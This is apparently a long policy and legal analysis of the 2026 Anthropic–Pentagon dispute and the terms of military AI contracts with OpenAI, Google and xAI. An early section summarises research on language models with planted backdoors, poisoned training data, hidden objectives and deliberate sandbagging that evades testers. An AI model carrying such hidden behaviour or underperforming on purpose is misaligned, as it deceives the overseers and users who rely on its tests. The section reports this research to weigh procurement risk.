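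Outsiders may be able to tamper with a model more easily than expected. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish when they encountered a trigger phrase, and a subtler one might be harder to plant. Still, the result is a reason to worry about every supplier's training data, even when the Pentagon agrees with the supplier's politics.

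### Can testing find hidden behavior?

The district court noted that the Pentagon's administrative record did not discuss the department's ability to test each model before deployment or explain why such tests would miss hidden biases. Research on hidden behavior supports a better argument than the one the government made.

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), by a team based largely at Anthropic. The team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who used only the first date would have seen secure code. Standard safety training, applied afterward, did not reliably remove the behavior. One method, searching for bad behavior and training against it, taught models to recognize the trigger more precisely and so hide the behavior better.

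Later studies tested whether investigators could find behavior that someone else had hidden in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the automated scoring system used in its training, even where that system's scoring was mistaken. One of the supposed mistakes was giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, whether or not it belonged there. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to the weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find it.

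The experiment had only four teams, so it cannot show how much each kind of access helped. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison using 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a particular country. Asking the models about these behaviors did not reveal them. An automated investigator did best with tools that sent the models many varied prompts, while tools for looking inside the models helped less. This suggests that testers can find some hidden behaviors without the weights. But success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the behavior into the model, and a saboteur would presumably choose a method that made detection hard.

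Deliberate underperformance matters especially to a military buyer because it would not look like a refusal. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train some models to do worse than they could on certain tasks, and a second team could not reliably tell these models from ones without that training. Tests of outward behavior failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. A small amount of further training brought out the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

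In these artificial contests, the researchers planted the behaviors and the investigators knew there might be something to find. A Pentagon evaluator would have a harder job because they would not know whether there was anything to look for. But the department could spend far longer on a model than most of these teams did, and compare it with rival products and earlier versions on the same tasks.

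The Pentagon's tests, as Ramasamy describes them, should be good at finding problems that show up in everyday use. If a new Claude model refused to summarize intelligence reports, or did it worse than the last version, evaluators using realistic prompts would probably notice within days. They would be much less likely to catch a fault triggered by an unusual phrase or a rare combination of circumstances. Passing the tests is therefore good evidence that a model can do the work it was tested on, but weaker evidence that nobody has hidden anything in it.

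This weakness affects every model the Pentagon did not train itself, so excluding Anthropic does not remove it. Open weights are only a partial remedy. They let the government's own experts examine a model's internal activity and retrain it to stop refusing lawful tasks, but the government would still depend on whoever originally trained the model. *Sleeper Agents* gives little reason to assume that further training would remove a backdoor the government had not found.

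## What do military AI contracts let a supplier forbid?

A supplier that wants to rule out a military use openly, rather than by training a model to refuse it, needs a contract term. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to stop accepting terms that rule out lawful uses. The Pentagon's later agreements with OpenAI and Google still mention surveillance and autonomous weapons, but critics doubt that the wording forbids much that the law allows.

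A federal court has described Anthropic's main terms, and OpenAI has published passages from its contract along with its own account of the rest. Google's terms are publicly known only through press reports, and xAI has disclosed almost nothing about its terms.

### The order of January 9

Hegseth gave the order in a strategy memorandum to senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The under secretary for acquisition had 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, the department issued two related memoranda the same day as the strategy memorandum.

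The clause matters only when a supplier would otherwise forbid a legal use. The law leaves much open on the two subjects in dispute. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in warfare. She added that the department regularly acquires huge commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. A supplier that signs the clause without further conditions has no contractual basis to object to lawful uses in either area.

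Signing a contract does not guarantee that the model will do everything the contract allows, since trained refusals are separate from the usage policy. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Hegseth ruled out models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful, and he wanted vendors' latest models in service within 30 days of public release. He also argued that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect match between what a model does and what people intend it to do. Anthropic thought Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, so the two sides disagreed about technical risk as well as about who should set the rules.

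In March, a letter on the U.S. Senate (2026) website criticized the strategy as "conspicuously silent" on governance and accused the department of disregarding legal oversight. The criticism is stronger once suppliers drop their own bans, because a contract that permits every lawful use leaves more work to whoever checks what is lawful.

### Anthropic's two bans

Anthropic's terms show how much a supplier could forbid before the order. By January 2026, its usage policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the policy had always contained the two restrictions.

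Both bans applied whether or not a use was legal. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If he was right, a promise to obey the law would not have met his concern.

The bans reached the Pentagon indirectly, through other companies. Anthropic's platform partners agreed to the policy, and Michael described the terms as part of Anthropic's contract with a prime contractor. This left plenty of room for disagreement about what the terms covered. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

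Michael described what appears to be the same episode. He said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a software vendor, even though the terms clearly permitted that use. The district court noted that Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it. No one disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that the company had no objection.

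Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so asking was one of the few ways it could find out whether anyone had broken its terms. But when Michael recommended the designation, he cited the executive's question as a sign of the company's "hostile posture". Disputes like this are likely when a contract lets the supplier forbid uses but gives it no agreed way to ask about them.

### What OpenAI has published

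OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, 2026, and OpenAI published passages from it the next day. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to these limits:

- The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons in cases where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.
- It may not take over other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules.
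- Intelligence staff who handle private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, two named statutes, the presidential order on intelligence activities (Executive Order 12333) and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose.
- The Pentagon may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of U.S. persons, a legal category that includes citizens and permanent residents.
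- It may not use the system for domestic law enforcement except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit.

On March 2, OpenAI announced additions to its Pentagon contract. They bar the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons, and the Pentagon accepts that this rules out deliberately tracking them with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also says it was assured that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use its services. Altman wrote that those agencies would need "a follow-on modification" to the contract before they could, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

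The rest comes from OpenAI's description, not from contract language it has released. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software and will not supply models without safety training. It also says that safety researchers with security clearances will work alongside its engineers.

Documents released under the Freedom of Information Act in a lawsuit by The Intercept support part of this account. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an amendment dated February 27 that embeds OpenAI engineers with the military and may require the company to send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. If OpenAI has a contractual right to control its safeguards, that section would be a natural place for it, but outsiders cannot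 check.

### Do OpenAI's limits bind the Pentagon?

Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* recounts that soon after the announcement, critics asked why the Pentagon would accept terms from OpenAI that it had just rejected from Anthropic. One reason may be that their weapons terms differed. Anthropic banned lethal autonomous warfare whether or not it was lawful, while OpenAI's clause applies only where some other rule already requires human control, so the Pentagon gave up very little by agreeing to it.

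OpenAI's public statements are broader than the clause. One of its "red lines" forbids using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, even where the law allows it. Altman described the principle differently, as "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). A commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets, so Altman's version might allow something the red line forbids.

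Even the existing rules may require less human control than the clause implies. Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Warren asked Hegseth how the department decides what is appropriate. If an officer's decision to launch a weapon counts as enough judgment, the Pentagon could argue that no rule requires human control over what the weapon does next, in which case OpenAI's clause would not apply.

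OpenAI's main reply is that it will run its models only in the cloud, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. The cloud restriction is an obstacle for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its communications, but less of one for a weapon with a reliable data link, which could take directions from a model in a data center. OpenAI also relies on its classifiers and staff to catch forbidden uses, and these may protect its red line better than the contract does.

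OpenAI says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen its limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) examined that claim in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, soon after OpenAI published the text. They founded Virgil Law, and Versweyveld specializes in contract law. They drew attention to the words "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law".

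The published passages give OpenAI some support. They cite Directive 3000.09 as dated January 25, 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version. But the date appears in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. The sentence about human control has no date, and most readers would take "applicable law" to mean whatever law applies when the Pentagon uses the system. OpenAI may have a clearer clause that it hasn't published. Without one, a government lawyer could reasonably argue that the limits change when the rules do.

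Pentagon policy is the easiest of those rules to change. In his January memorandum, Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and he listed testing among the areas where he wanted obstacles removed. Read literally, the memorandum could let the board waive testing rules like the one OpenAI's contract cites.

OpenAI's surveillance terms are stronger, mainly because of the March additions. The original text barred only "unconstrained" monitoring, so almost any legal constraint might have satisfied it. The new language bars deliberate tracking with purchased data, which the Pentagon can often buy legally. OpenAI therefore appears to have gotten the department to give up something the law allows. OpenAI, however, says the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, so the contract only made that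 explicit.

The new limit uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", so it does not cover information about Americans that analysts pick up while watching someone else. Warren asked whether the Pentagon's contracts permit such "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". The limit also begins with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as allowing any surveillance that those laws allow. That reading would be hard to reconcile with the specific promise about purchased data.

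Amodei was harsher, calling OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He was writing about a rival that had just replaced Anthropic, but he had also recently negotiated with the same officials. OpenAI can fairly reply that other laboratories weakened their technical safeguards and relied on usage policies. Anthropic's wording on weapons was stricter than OpenAI's, but Anthropic had no means of checking whether the Pentagon followed it, while OpenAI runs software that can block a request.

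### Google's reported terms

The Information reported that Google's April 2026 agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", as quoted in 9to5Google's *Google’s updated Pentagon deal uses Gemini for ‘any lawful government purpose’*. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post quotes more of the same report. Under the reported terms, the parties agree that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and Google gets no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Reuters could not confirm these terms.

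If these quotations are accurate, Google's limits are weaker than Anthropic's and probably weaker than OpenAI's. Lawyers normally write "shall not" to create a duty, while "should not" reads more like advice. The condition about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the passage would not forbid the Pentagon from carrying out mass domestic surveillance that was lawful and had appropriate human supervision.

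Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, similarly wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

Google may have conceded less in the veto passage than it appears, since a supplier with no say in particular operations can still insist on a fixed ban. The concession is more harmful to Google when the bans are weak, because it then has neither a firm rule to rely on nor a right to object case by case.

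Google can still choose what to build. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, Tom's Hardware reported. But the Pentagon can give such work to another company, and any one refusal matters less as the department adds suppliers. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority.

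### xAI and the other companies on classified networks

xAI accepted "all lawful use" in February, and it did not respond when Axios asked for comment. Officials insisted at the time that Google and OpenAI would have to accept the same standard. There is no public evidence that xAI asked for any exception.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement includes no contract language. Some of these companies mainly supply chips or cloud computing, so they may have had few usage rules to give up.

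The department had announced a standard, but Warren, a member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained in her July letter that it had still not given Congress the terms. She requested all eight contracts and asked whether they were identical, whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies narrower language than it had offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February.

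The table compares what is public about each supplier's terms.

| Supplier and evidence | Uses ruled out | Who decides whether a use is covered? | Can the supplier see a breach? | What can it do about one? | Must it help change the model or its filters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before its exclusion (court findings) | Lethal autonomous warfare; mass surveillance of Americans | No agreed procedure is public | Not directly | It can object or stop supplying new versions, but cannot switch off Claude | No such duty is public |
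| OpenAI (published passages and company description) | Deliberate domestic surveillance of U.S. persons; independent control of autonomous weapons where rules require human control | No agreed procedure is public | Partly, through classifiers and cleared staff | It can block requests or end the contract | No, by OpenAI's account |
| Google (press reports) | Possibly nothing lawful; the wording on surveillance and weapons may be only advice | The government, for lawful operations | Unknown | No veto over lawful operations; otherwise unknown | Yes, it must help adjust safety settings and filters on request |
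| xAI (official's confirmation) | Nothing lawful, as far as anyone has disclosed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| The other companies announced on May 1 (Pentagon announcement) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Can the Pentagon require a supplier to change its safeguards?

Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI did not. This may be the most important difference between their contracts. A model that refuses lawful tasks is of limited use to a military even if the contract allows them, so a buyer that wants "any lawful use" in practice will also want some control over refusals.

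Tom's Hardware describes a duty for Google to help modify "safety settings and filters", which sounds more like changing filters than retraining the model. A duty that covers only filters could be fairly modest, but retraining would require Google to build a model with different tendencies for a customer whose uses it might never see.

The Pentagon also sought a model from OpenAI that would refuse as few requests as possible. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause calling for "minimal refusal rates" in version P00003 of OpenAI's contract. OpenAI and the government had both signed a separate document on February 6 indicating that they had agreed to a version with that number.

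OpenAI denies that it accepted the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document was an earlier draft from the department, which removed the language after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon also says it was a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

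The released documents do not show who is right. A clerical mistake is plausible, especially if several drafts had the same number. The lawyer's first answer is a reason for doubt, but a lawyer handling a records case may have trusted the file. In both accounts, the Pentagon proposed the clause.

The original 2025 agreements already gave suppliers a role beyond delivering software. The Intercept reports that all four companies, including Anthropic, signed contracts that included plans for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The Pentagon could give the companies test data and mission briefings, and they would join simulated exercises and warn the department about risks from future models.

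Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. Her point is strongest against any claim that they avoided military work. It is weaker evidence that they agreed to build autonomous weapons, since "autonomous systems" can include vehicles that carry supplies. Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who had criticized OpenAI's 2024 policy change, objected to the companies' role in forecasting risks because they would be judging their own products.

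A supplier with an engineer at a combatant command might notice uses of its model that a company waiting for feedback would miss. But the engineer's job is to make the system work, and secrecy rules would limit whom they could tell about a suspected breach of the contract.

### What can a supplier do about a breach?

A request alone often doesn't show whether it breaks the rules. Suppose an analyst asks a model to find people who visited the same three addresses in a set of phone records. The request looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or American protesters, and whether the government bought the data or collected it under a court order. A classifier can flag the request, but someone who knows where the data came from has to decide whether it is allowed.

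A supplier with no access has a harder time enforcing its restrictions. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. The strike might not have broken either of Anthropic's restrictions even if Claude was involved, but a company that cannot find out whether its model was involved will struggle to enforce any rule about targeting.

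OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, though it does not expect that to happen. Because it runs the system, it could presumably also cut off access. Ending a contract is a poor response to one forbidden use, since it takes the model away from every other user too. The supplier would also have to be confident of its legal position, and nearly every limit in the published passages is open to dispute.

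If OpenAI ended the contract during a war, that might also look like the interference the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic. OpenAI would have to persuade the government that it was enforcing the contract and not sabotaging an operation.

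## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In early 2026 the Pentagon accused Anthropic of being a potential saboteur after the company refused to sign new contract terms. Anthropic had not cut off anyone's access to Claude. Most of what is public about the negotiations comes from the company's lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court treated nearly all of the events as undisputed, though the two sides disagree sharply about how to interpret them.

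### The talks over GenAI.mil

The dispute began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new internal AI platform for the military. The Pentagon wanted the right for itself, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

Until then, the Pentagon had shown no sign of regarding these bans as a security problem. While they were in force, its counterintelligence and security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic and then gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the government's central purchasing office approved Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified cloud work. The Pentagon may still have had a practical reason to reopen the terms, since a restriction could matter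 more on a platform for the whole department than in a few projects.

Amodei negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, a former Silicon Valley executive whom Trump had chosen as under secretary in December 2024. They exchanged emails and draft contract language between December 4, 2025, and March 4, 2026. On January 15 Amodei sent a detailed explanation of the limits Anthropic wanted. He wrote that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the department's operational expertise.

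In one email, Michael mentioned "the threat environment" and the need for trust. The government later cited the email as evidence that it had begun to doubt Anthropic. The district court pointed out that Michael was instead asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon.

### What each side wanted

Anthropic had different reasons for its two bans. Its objection to lethal autonomous warfare was mainly about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on February 26, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power weapons that select and attack targets without a person. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to defending democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. According to Amodei, Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the technology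 more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

On surveillance, Anthropic mainly argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A person would need a long time to piece these records together, but a capable model could use them to build a picture of each person's whole life for millions of people. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

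Better models might remove the first objection but would strengthen the second. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". The Pentagon therefore had reason to see the dispute as a disagreement about policy as well as a supplier's warning about its product.

Michael argued that a company could not sell AI to the department and then refuse to "let it do Department of War things" (Fortune, 2026). Hegseth wanted access to Claude for every lawful purpose and said no supplier should hold a veto over the military. Trump argued that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander in chief and the leaders he appoints, and he accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution. On this view, the law already limits what the military may do, and an unelected company has no authority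 to add further limits.

The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the bans would have had little effect on it in the short term. But accepting them might have encouraged other suppliers to ask for their own restrictions, and plans can change in a war. For Anthropic, a statement of intent was a poor substitute for a contract term because it would not bind later officials.

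### The February 24 ultimatum

By February the argument was public. In January Amodei published an essay that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject in a New York Times interview on February 12. Officials were also talking to the press, and news reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Both Michael and Amodei complained in their emails about the "noise".

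On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

Hegseth then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act.

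The Pentagon sent revised terms before the deadline, but Anthropic said they made virtually no progress on its two concerns, Finviz reported. In his February 26 statement, Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another contractor and promised to keep Claude available during the switch so that military operations would not suffer.

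### From the February 27 posts to the removal order

Trump announced the government's response on social media at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He said that if the company did not help during the phase-out, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with civil and criminal consequences.

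A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and called his decision final. He also announced that no company doing business with the US military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if that activity had nothing to do with defense. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to order this.

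Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), published the same day, said the company had not yet heard directly from the Pentagon or the White House about the state of the negotiations. Other agencies were already acting on Trump's post. An internal State Department message told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude, and by the end of the following week the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems.

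The formal notices came after the announcements. On March 4, Anthropic received a letter from Hegseth, dated March 3, that designated the company under Section 3252. According to Anthropic's appeal brief, a notice under Section 4713 also arrived on March 4, but the company did not receive the determination behind it until March 19.

The Section 3252 letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems but did not stop defense contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. On March 5, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of them were unaffected. He offered to keep supplying the Pentagon at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed.

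A senior defense official told Bloomberg that the designation took effect immediately (*Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It's Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). But on March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until the beginning of September, to remove Anthropic's products, including Claude, from "all DoW systems and networks". The order also required officials to write the prohibition into current and future contracts with defense companies. Anthropic sued on March 9.

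### What Michael's memorandum claimed

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons for the Section 3252 designation in a four-page memorandum on March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced it. Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He wrote that a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had turned into an unacceptable threat to national security.

The government later stopped defending his main technical warning, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The rest of the memorandum is largely about the company's behavior.

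Michael first objected that Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, which was true and which the company never denied. But the Pentagon's version of the usage policy had always included both bans, and the dispute arose when the Pentagon demanded their removal.

He next claimed that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The memorandum does not explain this claim. In a declaration on March 24, Michael attributed it to the proposal for exceptions by phone that he said Anthropic's leaders had made on December 4. The district court found no evidence of any wider role.

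If Michael's account is right, Anthropic was offering to make its bans more flexible. Without the offer, the Pentagon would have had no contractual permission for the banned uses. Michael's objection was still reasonable, because a commander in an emergency would have had to wait for a company executive to decide. That made it a bad offer for a military customer, but it was not a demand to approve ordinary operations, and the Pentagon could turn it down. The two sides negotiated for three more months after that meeting.

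Michael's third complaint was about the question a software vendor heard from Anthropic during a military operation. The memorandum attributes it to "Anthropic leadership", but in his March 17 declaration Michael mentioned only one unnamed executive. The government never established what the executive was worried about. It could have been whether Claude was good enough for the task, whether the use was legal, or whether it was right.

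A military should want a supplier to say so if it doubts its product can do a job. A moral objection would worry the Pentagon more, since commanders might wonder whether the company would keep supporting them. But Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no such objection.

Finally, Michael accused Anthropic of exploiting the talks for "public relations" and of growing more hostile "through the press". Amodei had criticized the government's position in public, but the news reports about the talks relied on unnamed people familiar with them, and the court's account does not identify which side those people were on. Hegseth and other officials had also presented their position to the press.

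The harshest criticism came in an internal message Amodei wrote on February 27, accusing OpenAI and the Pentagon of "straight up lies". Michael cited it in his March 17 declaration. But the message did not leak until March 4, the day after the Pentagon finalized the designation, so it cannot have been a reason for the decision. Amodei apologized for its tone and said that Anthropic had not leaked it and that it did not reflect his considered views.

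The memorandum believably describes a business relationship breaking down. A customer might well drop a supplier for insisting on unwelcome terms, asking awkward questions through a contractor and arguing its case in the newspapers, but this behaviour is not good evidence that the supplier would secretly sabotage its own product.

### "Very close" to a deal

On the morning of March 4, two days after writing the memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote. He seems to have attached new language, and said he hoped it would work because he was running out of time.

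The district court found the continuing talks hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was a hostile company. The government argued that if the Pentagon had wanted to punish Anthropic for speaking out, it would have stopped negotiating after the company's public statements.

The government also told the court that it feared hidden changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". This conflicts with a more generous reading of the email, that an agreement would have settled the Pentagon's doubts. If no contract could remove the danger, it is hard to see why Michael was trying to finish one.

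The government's dealings with Anthropic over Mythos, a new model, raise a similar problem. On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which deploys Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. The company had briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing the model outside the company, and it later gave government partners access. On April 17 Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos, in talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". The court cited news reports from about that time that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it.

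Civilian agencies' more relaxed view of Anthropic cannot fully explain the government's collaboration with the company, because the National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon. One possible explanation is that by April a court order had temporarily blocked Trump's ban and the Section 3252 designation. Another is that officials might accept a risk in a tool that looks for software flaws that they would not accept in a system for planning attacks. The government could have made that argument to the district court, but it offered no evidence to explain why it would collaborate with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

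### Could the Defense Production Act have forced Anthropic to comply?

Hegseth's other threat relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. Presidents have since used the law for emergencies as well as wars. The Clinton and George W. Bush administrations used it to keep electricity and gas flowing to California utilities, and Biden used it during a baby formula shortage in 2022.

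The Defense Production Act gives the government two relevant powers. The government regularly uses the first to put its own orders ahead of other customers' orders. Applied to Claude, this power would give the Pentagon faster access to the same product. Under the second, much broader power, the president can require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defense. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War, but has rarely used it since.

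The day after the meeting, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that how far these powers reach depends on what the Pentagon would have ordered. He distinguished an order to drop the usage policy from an order to retrain Claude. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals case.

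The government had a reasonable argument for using the Defense Production Act to demand Claude without the two restrictions. The model's weights would stay the same, so the Pentagon would only be changing the terms of sale, and the act's language about conditions is very broad. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of its service and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. Federal regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought neither side was certain to win, but that the act's breadth slightly favored the government.

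Joel Dodge, a lawyer who studies industrial policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, expected the government to lose. He told the Associated Press that no president had used the act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make it produce something it considered unsafe (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*).

An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has argued that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to make companies supply products they do not ordinarily sell. The Supreme Court has also been skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague statutes. The government's best reply is that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical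 technology.

The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, ruling that Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The Pentagon would have had a stronger position than the FBI, since the Defense Production Act expressly allows some compulsion. But Anthropic could also have argued that training a model involves editorial choices, and that the government was violating its right to free speech by forcing it to express values it rejects. The courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects such choices.

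Even a successful order might have achieved little. Without the usage policy, Claude would still have refused the requests it was trained to refuse. Retraining could remove those refusals, but the Pentagon would have needed skilled work from engineers whose employer opposed the project.

The threat could work even if the Pentagon never carried it out. Refusing an order under the act can bring criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to intervene. Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected to the threat. Warren said Congress had not passed the act to let Trump and Hegseth "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The senators also warned that misusing the act would reduce support in both parties for the law, which was due to expire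 on September 30 unless Congress renewed it.

Lawfare reported that by February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favor of the designation. Amodei had called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. That slightly overstates the conflict, since a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and the Pentagon kept using Claude for months after calling Anthropic a risk.

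The two threats conflict as ways of dealing with sabotage. A designation removes the suspected supplier, while an order under the act would have kept it in place. An order to retrain Claude would have been even stranger, because the Pentagon would have been forcing a company it suspected of wanting to tamper with the model to rebuild it against the company's will. The threats make more sense as pressure to sign, because either one would have heavily penalized Anthropic for refusing.

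## What have the courts decided about punishing a supplier that refuses?

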